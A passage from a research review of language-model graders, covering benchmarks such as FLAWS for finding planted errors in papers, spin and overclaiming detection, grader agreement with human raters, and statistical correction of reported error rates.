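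| Test | What the grader judges | Where the support has to be |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | A paper's key claims | The rest of the paper |
| James and colleagues | Claims in a paper's abstract and introduction | The body of the paper |
| Bao and colleagues | A summary | The passage it summarises |
| *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* | An answer to a user's request | The document supplied with the request |
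| LLM-AggreFact | A claim | A source document |

A grader can check whether a source supports a claim only if it reads the source. In their test of AI reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues also planted citation errors, such as altering a figure quoted from another paper or reversing that paper's conclusion. Their own system, Skepthical, always reads the cited papers and found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

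On machine-learning papers the advantage disappeared, with Skepthical finding 53.3% and Claude Code 60.0%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew much of that literature. General knowledge of the field could expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Checking citations from memory is fact-checking, and it is likely to work worst for obscure papers, which are the ones readers most need help with.

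### Removing the support for a claim

*FLAWS* tests support within a document by leaving a paper's claim in place and damaging the argument for it. It consists of 713 paper–error pairs, built from papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 reads a paper and lists its main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer follows. The error has to be subtle, realistic and detectable from the text.
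3. A fresh copy of the model removes edits that are invalid or look too easy, and a program removes those it can't match to the original text.
4. The model searches the altered paper for the error. If it succeeds, the error is too easy and doesn't go into the test.
5. A program turns the remaining papers into PDFs and picks one error per paper at random from each model's set.

The check for easy errors removed the most: only 1,722 of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote passed it.

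One altered paper is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original, a bid doubles the score used to match a reviewer to a paper, from 0.26 to 0.52 for a typical text similarity of 0.52. In the altered version, a bid adds only 0.1, so the score rises to 0.36. The altered version still includes the claim that colluders can get assigned to as many as 30% of their target papers, which is doubtful if a bid raises the score so much less.

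A reader might not be able to detect this error from the text alone, because the altered experiment could still have produced the 30%. The only way to find out would be to run it again.

### How FLAWS scores localisation

The grader may return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. None may be longer than the longest passage in the answer key, so the grader can't quote the whole paper. The key includes the edited passages and any others that the error affects.

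A program compares each returned passage with each passage on the key:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) / (number of words in the longer passage)

For example, if the longer passage has 20 words and turning one passage into the other takes six insertions, deletions or replacements, the similarity is 0.7. The program also compares parts of passages, so a quotation can match even if it includes extra sentences. The grader scores a hit if the similarity exceeds 0.5 or if a language model judges that the passages match.

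The sixth of Grok 4's seven passages matched the altered formula in the collusion paper. The language-model judge missed the match, but it still counted because the similarity was 0.62.

To check this scoring, pairs of machine-learning researchers examined 285 results. They disagreed with each other on 32. On the other 253, the automatic scoring matched the researchers' answer 246 times, or 97%. That figure somewhat overstates the scoring's reliability because it leaves out the cases the researchers found hardest to judge.

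| Grader | Found with one guess | Found with three | Found with ten | Median number of passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from making more guesses. It led by 3.5 points with three guesses and by 19.3 points with ten.

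GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had written itself, even though it had missed all of them during filtering. More lenient final scoring explains some of this, but the result also suggests that a second reading can catch errors the first one missed, as happened on ContraDoc.

### What a low score means

The papers may also contain natural errors. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four per paper in the AI papers they selected. A grader that uses its three guesses on natural errors gets no credit for them on *FLAWS*, even though they are real mistakes.

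This could explain part of GPT-5's low score with three guesses, but it explains less of the 39.1% with ten. GPT-5 usually returned nine passages or fewer, so for most papers it could have returned at least one more.

People inspected 118 of the planted errors and rejected eight as invalid, mostly because the edit restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. If that rate holds for the whole test, even a perfect grader would find only about 93% of the planted errors.

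Other features of the test make graders look better than they are. The answer key for the collusion paper includes sentences that only report the 30% result. A grader could quote one of these for an unrelated reason and get credit for finding the error without having noticed the altered formula. *FLAWS* also doesn't check the returned passages that miss the planted error, so its scores don't measure precision. GPT-5 returned between eight and nine passages per paper on average, and the unchecked ones could be real mistakes or false alarms.

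### Using graders to score a checker's findings

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, studied serious, naturally occurring errors using 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a comment identifying a critical error. About half were in mathematics. Each checker could report up to five problems per paper. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then judged whether any reported problem was exactly the one in the withdrawal comment, and a hit counted only if both found a match.

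The best checker, o3, scored hits on 48.2% of the papers. It would have scored 80.4% with the Gemini judge alone and 50.2% with the o3 judge alone. The 30-point gap between the judges is much larger than the nine-point gap between o3 and the next-best checker. In one case, a checker reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors had mentioned an error in equation 13. The Gemini judge rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

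No human expert checked the judges' verdicts, so the only validation was comparing the two judges and requiring them to agree. That removes mistakes made by only one of them, but not mistakes they share. The judges were also the same models as two of the checkers, apart from a newer version of Gemini. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because both judges put o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last.

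Zhang and Abernethy also asked the judges whether each reported problem was real, this time giving them the paper but not its authors' comment. Both judges accepted 350 of o3's reports, but o3 had identified the error stated by the paper's authors in only about 118 papers, so many of the accepted reports were probably about other problems. If the judges were right, scoring a checker only against the known error would seriously understate its precision.

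### Source-based tests and borderline cases

On LLM-AggreFact, small specialised models can score about as well as much larger ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, averages 85.8 across the eleven datasets, compared with 87.0 for o3-mini and 83.7 for GPT-4o. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares a version of MiniCheck with GPT-4o on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck was slightly less accurate (83.1% against 84.3%) but much faster and cheaper. MiniCheck's performance varies with the material, though, and its macro-F1 ranged from 72.9% to 91.0% across six benchmarks in *InFi-Check* (2026).

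Detectors do worse on borderline cases than these averages suggest. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had often caused five automatic detectors to disagree, then had people label 660 summaries. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, and MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, barely better than guessing. The selection partly explains the low scores, because when two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. But MiniCheck was not used in the selection, so its low scores suggest that these cases really are hard.

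People find them hard too. Annotators could label a passage "unwanted" if it was clearly unfaithful, "benign" if the source didn't support it but a reader would accept it from common knowledge or logic, and "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree. The sentence about vocabulary in the library report would probably be benign. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category and benign summaries counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, and before that alpha was sometimes as low as zero.

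Later graders did much better on FaithBench. With FaithJudge, which shows the grader examples labelled by people, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% and o3-mini 84.0%, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). GPT-4o had scored 56.3% in the original test without examples, so graders may partly be learning which claims these annotators count as unsupported.

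Judging a long answer as a whole is even harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall it reports. The human raters judged 252 answers supported and 68 unsupported.

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly rejected (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
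| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Always "supported" | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

The benchmark uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judges, although both were less accurate than a rule that accepts every answer. Choosing them still makes sense, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate overall but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. However, when GPT-5 labeled an answer unsupported, people agreed only 40% of the time (46 out of 115).

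Newer models that judge one fact at a time agree much better with people. In *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human answer key was 0.791 for GPT-5.5 and 0.880 for Qwen3.6-Plus. The human annotators' agreement with each other, measured by alpha, was 0.61. A judge can agree with the key better than the annotators agree with each other if the key combines their labels, which removes some individual mistakes.

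### Conclusions stronger than the results

Overclaiming is a matter of degree, so some researchers use a scale instead of a yes-or-no label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-level scale of causal strength for comparing a paper's finding with a news report of it. For example, a claim that "X might cause Y" under some condition ranks above a claim that "X is associated with Y." The news report exaggerates if its claim ranks higher than the paper's.

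James and colleagues look for overclaiming within a single paper. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and had eight language models gather evidence from the rest of each paper. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the paper's peer reviews. James and colleagues use the average of these scores as the answer key.

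In a case study, they rewrote a claim about how a language model's representations of sentences change during training. The evidence stayed the same:

| Wording of the claim | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| The researchers "formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| The analyses indicate a "consistent" inward movement, which "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.60 |
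| The representations move towards the origin, with more areas now better defined | 0.20 |
| Observations suggest that this movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.10 |

The scores fall as the wording gets more cautious, as they should, but a grader that ignored the evidence and reacted only to words like "prove" would give similar scores. A better test would also keep the wording fixed and change the evidence. A good grader would then give "formally prove" a low score in a paper that contains a proof.

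Only two human evaluators checked the automatic scores, each rating 30 claims with their evidence. Krippendorff's alpha between the human and automatic scores was 0.62. Because language models produced the answer key, a grader may match it well because it shares their biases.

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) is a team of AI agents that writes research papers, and one agent checks the claims. Nguyen and Bagci tested this checker on both planted and natural overclaims. To plant overclaims, they exaggerated six claims in a finished paper, for instance by extending a result from one dataset to two. The checker flagged all six in each of three runs, with only two false alarms in total.

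The checker did worse on naturally occurring overclaims. Two people read five papers written by AI systems and judged that five sentences claimed too much and 173 were acceptable. The checker caught three of the five but also flagged 24 of the acceptable sentences, so only one in nine of its flags was correct.

One sentence the checker had missed claimed that wrong labels in the training data can make "a linear classifier" less accurate. The study had tested only one kind of linear classifier, logistic regression. The checker worked from a list of claims that the data supported, found the claim about logistic regression, and accepted the broader wording. When the same checker read the paper without the list, it flagged the sentence.

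Nguyen and Bagci had the checker list what each study had not tested, then examine every sentence that mentioned an item on the list or used a word such as "all". This version caught four of the five overclaims but also flagged 21 acceptable sentences. The improvement was only one sentence, and they designed the rules after seeing the human labels. Still, the idea is sensible, because a list of supported claims doesn't show the limits of the evidence.

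### Spin in medical trials

Medical researchers call exaggerated reporting of results "spin". In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials and 30 versions rewritten without spin. None of the trials found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. In one, the estimated risk of the disease progressing was 8% lower with the new treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The original abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, but the data can't establish that.

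On average, the models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 97%. All of these models are now old, so the average is weak evidence of how well current ones perform.

More importantly, models that detected spin were still influenced by it. When Yun and colleagues asked how beneficial a treatment was on a scale from 0 to 10, spin raised every model's rating by more than the 0.71 points it had added to human experts' ratings, including models that detected spin more than 80% of the time. A grader that scores a paper's overall quality may therefore reward an overclaim that it would have flagged if asked about it directly.

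A grader that checks one claim at a time would miss some spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes trial reports that omit a disappointing outcome or add a more favourable one. Every sentence in such a report can be supported. To detect this, a grader has to compare the outcomes the researchers planned to measure with those they reported. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on one part of this task, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. The best combination of three models had an F1 of 0.78. Earlier researchers had reported 0.87 to 0.90 for specially trained models, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

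Spin in an abstract also carries over into summaries of it. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then had three of the models rate the treatments from those summaries. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

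## How far do graders agree with human raters, and how do their errors distort a reported score?

A grader's rate of agreement with human raters is more informative when the raters agree with each other. If two careful readers reach opposite verdicts on a passage, no grader can match both.

People can agree very closely on whether two passages contradict each other once someone has pointed them out. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them. In one agreement, an unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach from 1 March 2024 in one sentence and only from 15 May in another. Annotators reviewed the planted contradictions, along with pairs of passages flagged by automatic detectors, and decided whether each pair was a real contradiction. They agreed on 96% of the 100 pairs within a document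 (a kappa of 0.91) and on about 95% of the 306 pairs from two different documents (0.83).

Most of that drop in kappa comes from higher chance agreement, not extra disagreement. The detectors' reported scores imply that 38 of the 100 pairs were real contradictions, but only 51 of the 306, and raters agree by chance more often when one label is much more common than the other.

### Checking a contradiction and finding one

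These annotators had both passages in front of them. When people instead read whole documents and rated their quality, they noticed the contradiction in only 43% of cases. (Mantravadi and colleagues give no sample size for this figure.)

Readers who have to find contradictions, rather than check ones already pointed out, can disagree because they overlook different ones. Suppose half the documents in a set contain one contradiction, and two readers agree perfectly about what counts as a contradiction. Each notices 43% of them, independently of the other, and neither raises false alarms. They reach the same verdict on a faulty document with probability 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51 and always agree on the consistent documents, so their overall agreement is about 75%. Each reader calls 21.5% of the documents inconsistent, so chance agreement is 66% and kappa is only about 0.27. Real readers probably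 miss many of the same contradictions, which would raise kappa.

Finding the evidence is also slow. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators checking summaries against their sources spent the most time locating the relevant passages. A grader that has to search whole documents shouldn't be expected to match the kappa of 0.91, which came from people who didn't have to search.

### Where experts disagree

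Even experts with identical information can disagree if the rules leave a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners scored the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions using the same grading rules and model answers, yet their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.36.

Three answers caused most of the disagreement. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The rules don't specify whether such an omission makes the reasoning unusable or just imperfect, so both readings are defensible. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73.

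Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 language models grade the same answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged 5 or more, three averaged between 4 and 5, and one averaged 2.33. None consistently matched the strict examiner's scores. Three leading models agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77, but this doesn't show that they grade better than the human examiners, because they may all interpret the rules the same way. Choosing a grader for its agreement with the average examiner also tends to exclude graders whose scores reflect the minority view.

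This evidence comes from essay grading, and with 15 answers the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha is −0.09 to 0.71. But consistency checks can have the same problem with borderline cases, such as ContraDoc's contradictions in emotion, and a high score for agreement with the majority would hide it.

Sometimes the text is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes summaries that are faithful to the source on one reading and unfaithful on another. For example, "the board approved a plan to cut costs in March" could mean that the approval came in March or that the cuts were planned for March. If the source puts the approval in March and the cuts in June, two annotators can give opposite labels without either making a mistake.

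A low kappa can also occur when people rarely disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether each required step appeared in analyses of human-rights cases. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14 because nearly every step was present. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore also give the raw agreement and how common each label was.

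### How closely do graders match people?

The most relevant recent results concern factual support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people judged whether each of 70 medical claims was fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the quotation paired with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with each of them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85).

The grader differed from one annotator on six claims and from the other on eight, and each time it rated the support lower than the person did. Kappa doesn't show this bias, but someone using the grader to count unsupported claims would overcount them.

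How strict a grader looks can depend on who checks it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares graders with two annotators on claims from AI-generated search answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. Measured against the other annotator's labels, it flagged at most five of 55 supported claims and missed one of 46 unsupported ones. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims that both labelled. They checked the graders on different claims, which may explain part of the difference, but a study with only one annotator could have found GPT-5.2 strict or not, depending on the annotator.

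The comparison with people can also vary between datasets. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two annotators and GPT-4o labelled 150 answers from each of three question sets:

| Question set | Agreement between the two people | GPT-4o's agreement with each person |
|---|---|---|
| NQOpen | 96% | 84% and 82.6% |
| HotpotQA | 91% | 93% and 91% |
| WebQ | 88% | 89% and 84% |

GPT-4o matched or came close to human agreement on HotpotQA and WebQ. On NQOpen it was 12 to 13 points below human agreement, although its agreement with people was almost as high there as on WebQ.

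Measured agreement also depends on how people check the grader. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person who was shown a grader's judgments about evidence agreed with 91.2% of one set of 1,000 and 88.4% of another. When a person scored 200 answers independently, they agreed with the grader on whether an answer was correct 82% of the time. These are different tasks, but seeing a verdict may also make someone more likely to accept it. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, annotators rechecked a label whenever a language model disagreed with it. This corrects real mistakes but misses those that people and models share, so the measured agreement between them will be slightly too high.

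*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports slightly lower agreement on single sentences. An annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and the best grader, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, disagreed on up to 28.6%.

Some samples are too small to support any conclusion. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared three open models with one legal expert on 30 documents, judging whether sets of passages from human-rights cases were sufficient to show that a violation had occurred. Llama 3.1 agreed most with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to strong agreement. Namazov and colleagues call the scores unreliable. The interval's width shrinks with the square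 root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 0.1 either side would take about 330 documents.

Even a grader that resembles a typical human rater may be a poor substitute for several people. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations. Replacing one person with GPT-4o mostly left agreement unchanged or raised it slightly, but GPT-4o's correlation with the majority rating averaged only 0.72. Ratings from two people plus a model correlated at 0.83 with the original majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. The models are old and the task is more subjective than finding contradictions, but the comparison is useful for anyone deciding whether to pay for another annotator.

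### Does a grader agree with itself?

Turning off random sampling doesn't always make a grader repeat its scores. Akarajaradwong and colleagues turned it off and had three models each score the bar-exam answers three times. Alpha between a model's runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Graders are less stable when the prompt changes. Without the grading rules, GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points, and alpha between the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Without the model answers, alpha fell to 0.47. In *DocScope*, putting several items into one prompt lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's kappa with the human answer key by 0.053.

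Namazov and colleagues tried a subtler change. They gave the models examples of the expert's judgments, with either the expert's own brief comments or a polished version of them. When the models judged whether the passages supported a violation, polishing the comments lowered Gemma's kappa from 0.15 to 0.05 and Mixtral's from 0.13 to 0.03. The test used 30 documents, so these differences could be due to chance. The wording of the main question can matter much more, as it did for GPT-4 on ContraDoc.

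A grader can also contradict itself when asked for the same judgment in two forms. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had models score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and also choose the better answer in each pair. The scores conflicted with the choices in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. A consistency grader with this problem might give one report the higher score but pick the other as more consistent.

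Some of these conflicts are not real contradictions, because Wang and colleagues also count a conflict when the model gives two answers the same score but picks one as better. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 4 even though one is slightly better. A grader can also make a scale coarser by using only a few of its values, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it gave each of the 15 bar-exam answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

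A model's pairwise choices can also contradict each other. It may choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C, or rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. GPT-4o made at least one such error in 24.3% of groups of five answers. Many of these errors involved ties, which Wang and colleagues recorded whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers.

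One remedy is to use the model's probabilities as well as its final answer. Suppose a grader gives one text a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. Both would normally score 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.9. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its choices from 28.0% to 22.6%. For pairwise choices, adding up the probabilities from both orders reduced the share of groups with an error from 24.3% to 6.0%. The method therefore helps most when a grader ranks texts by comparing them.

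A repeatable grader can still be wrong every time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Repeating the check would have given the same result without revealing these missed defects.

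### Why the same grader can be right 86% or 24% of the time

As CLAIRE's false alarms on Wikipedia showed, a grader's precision drops when errors are rare. Take a grader with a recall of 0.60 that wrongly flags 10% of consistent documents, which is fairly close to GPT-6 Sol's performance on ContraDoc. This is what the invented grader would do with 1,000 documents:

| Share of documents that are faulty | Faulty documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
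|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 350 | 86% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 105 | 6% |

In many test sets, including ContraDoc, about half the texts are faulty, but in a collection of carefully edited documents the share might be 5%. A grader with 86% precision on the test set could then have 24% precision on the collection, even if its rates of detection and false alarms stay the same.

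In *LegalWiz*, the best detector's precision was 89.5% on pairs within a document but 66.1% on pairs from different documents, mostly because real contradictions were rarer between documents. The detector combined an entailment model with GPT-4o and, when they disagreed, followed whichever was more confident. Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions between documents are much harder to detect, and the detector's recall did fall, from 89.5% to 76.5%. Its false-alarm rate hardly changed, at 4 out of 62 consistent pairs within documents and 20 out of 255 between them. If 38% of the pairs between documents had been real contradictions, as they were within documents, its precision would have been about 86%.

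The table also shows how errors distort a reported rate of faulty documents. When 5% are faulty, the grader flags 12.5%, and when 50% are faulty, it flags 35%, so a tenfold difference in the true rate appears as less than a threefold difference in the reported rate. The reported rate is correct only when 20% of the documents are faulty; it is too high below that point and too low above it.

### Correcting the reported rate

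If we know a grader's recall and false-alarm rate, we can work back from the share it flags to the share that is faulty. Let θ be the true share of faulty documents, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share flagged. Flags come from faulty documents that the grader catches and consistent ones that it wrongly flags, so

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Researchers often use the specificity s, the share of consistent documents that the grader correctly passes, instead of the false-alarm rate. Since f = 1 − s, the formula becomes

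θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

If the grader above flags 30% of a collection, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%. At that rate, the grader would catch 60% of the faulty documents, which is 24% of the collection, and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, which is 6%, for a total of 30%. The correction estimates how many documents are faulty but doesn't identify them. A fifth of the flagged documents are still false alarms, and the faulty documents the grader misses make up 16% of the collection.

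In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive results on a medical test is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a formula to correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the grader's recall and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the size of that sample.

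The interval around a corrected rate can be wide. Suppose people label 100 faulty and 100 consistent documents to measure the grader's error rates, and the grader then screens 1,000 more and flags 30%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate of 40% a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 52%. The interval for the uncorrected 30% is only about three points either side, but it doesn't contain the true rate of 40%.

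The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The grader must flag faulty documents more often than consistent ones. If it flags both equally often, r − f is zero and the formula has no answer.
- The human labels must be right. If annotators overlook real contradictions that the grader catches, the measured false-alarm rate will be too high.
- The recall and false-alarm rate must be the same in the new collection as in the labelled sample. The share of faulty documents can differ, which is the method's main attraction.

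The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because testers often measure recall on planted errors. If the grader's recall on natural errors is 0.45 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate in the example should be 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%, instead of 40%.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Correcting a grader's scores for two writers with error rates measured on only one writer's stories can rank the writers in the wrong order. For example, a grader might catch 60% of writer A's faulty stories but only 30% of writer B's, whose contradictions are subtler, and wrongly flag 10% of each writer's consistent stories. If 20% of A's stories and 30% of B's are actually faulty, the grader flags 20% of A's and 16% of B's. These raw scores are already in the wrong order, and correcting both with A's error rates leaves A at 20% but lowers B to 12%, widening the gap from four points to eight. With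 error rates measured on B's stories, the same correction gives B's true rate of 30%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though the data were two small models' answers to biology exam questions, not documents. The difference r − f, called Youden's J, measures how well a grader separates the two kinds of answer. For the grader Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Because the formula divides by J, a small mistake in the error rates has a large effect when J is small. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and being cautious whenever it is low or differs between them.

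He also tests PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. Suppose people find that 36% of a random sample of documents are faulty, while the grader flags 28% of that sample and 30% of the whole collection. The sample seems to have a slightly smaller share of faulty documents than the collection, so PPI++ raises the estimate from 36% to at most 38%, and by less if the grader is less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ worked better with weak graders than Rogan and Gladen's formula did. However, people have to label documents from each collection being compared, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled sample has a different share of faulty items from the collection. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when people can label a random sample of the documents in question. Rogan and Gladen's formula is useful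 when the only labels come from elsewhere and there is good reason to think the grader's error rates also apply to these documents.

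## Does asking for a justification bring graders closer to human raters?

A grader can give a verdict with no reasons, write its reasons and then the verdict, or give the verdict and then justify it. It may also be a reasoning model, trained to write a long reasoning trace before every answer. Studies of the effect of "reasoning" compare different pairs of these four set-ups, which is one reason their results conflict. Some also measure agreement with people, while others measure accuracy against an answer key.

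### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If a grader writes its reasons before its verdict, the verdict depends on those reasons as well as on the prompt and the document, so different reasons can lead to a different verdict. If it writes the verdict first, the verdict depends only on the prompt and the document, and writing the reasons afterward cannot change it.

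The library report lists branch enrolments of 40, 35 and 30 people, "115 in all". A grader that adds the three figures first can use the correct total, 105, when it decides on a verdict. If it answers "consistent" before adding them, it may still work out the total afterwards, but then it can only contradict its own answer or explain the gap away.

Asking for a justification can affect the verdict even when the grader gives its verdict first, because the request is part of the input x. When a reasoning model gives its verdict before its justification, its hidden reasoning still comes before both.

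### The first comparisons

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate news summaries that people had already rated. They varied only the end of the prompt and averaged 20 sampled ratings per summary. The table shows how well the averages matched the human ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how similarly they rank the items. For both, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

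| End of the prompt | Consistency with the article: Pearson | Consistency with the article: Kendall | Coherence: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Score only" | 0.328 | 0.185 | 0.344 |
| A question, with no limit on the reply | 0.476 | 0.334 | 0.460 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.473 | 0.337 | 0.557 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.537 | 0.340 | 0.635 |

Chiang and Lee concluded that ChatGPT should always explain its ratings. For consistency, though, most of the gain came from removing the words "score only" from the prompt. Without those words, ChatGPT still replied mostly with a bare number, but its ratings matched people's about as well as when it explained them afterwards. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating chooses one that is easier to defend. That can't account for the gain in the second row, where ChatGPT wasn't told to explain.

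Writing the reasons first made more difference when ChatGPT judged whether chatbot replies were grounded in the information supplied. Pearson's correlation with the human ratings was 0.563 for the open question, 0.580 when ChatGPT rated first and 0.725 when it analysed first. However, the Kendall correlations for the last two are identical to three decimal places on all four qualities tested, so someone probably copied one row into the other.

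### How reasons can throw information away

Written reasons can also narrow a grader's probabilities for the possible scores. Suppose it has to rate the consistency of a report from 1 to 5, and the report contains a contradiction that is easy to miss. The probabilities might look like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasons | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3.75 |
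| After reasons that mention no problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| After reasons that mention the contradiction | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The mean of 3.75 reflects the grader's doubt and would rank this report below one with a mean of 4.5. Once the grader has written a paragraph that mentions no problem, it will almost certainly give a 5, and the score will no longer reflect that doubt.

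Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that graders' score distributions narrowed when they wrote reasons first. For GPT-4o scoring one answer at a time, the standard deviation fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. The paper also used four models' scores of chatbot answers to predict which of two answers was better. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, predictions were more accurate without reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons.

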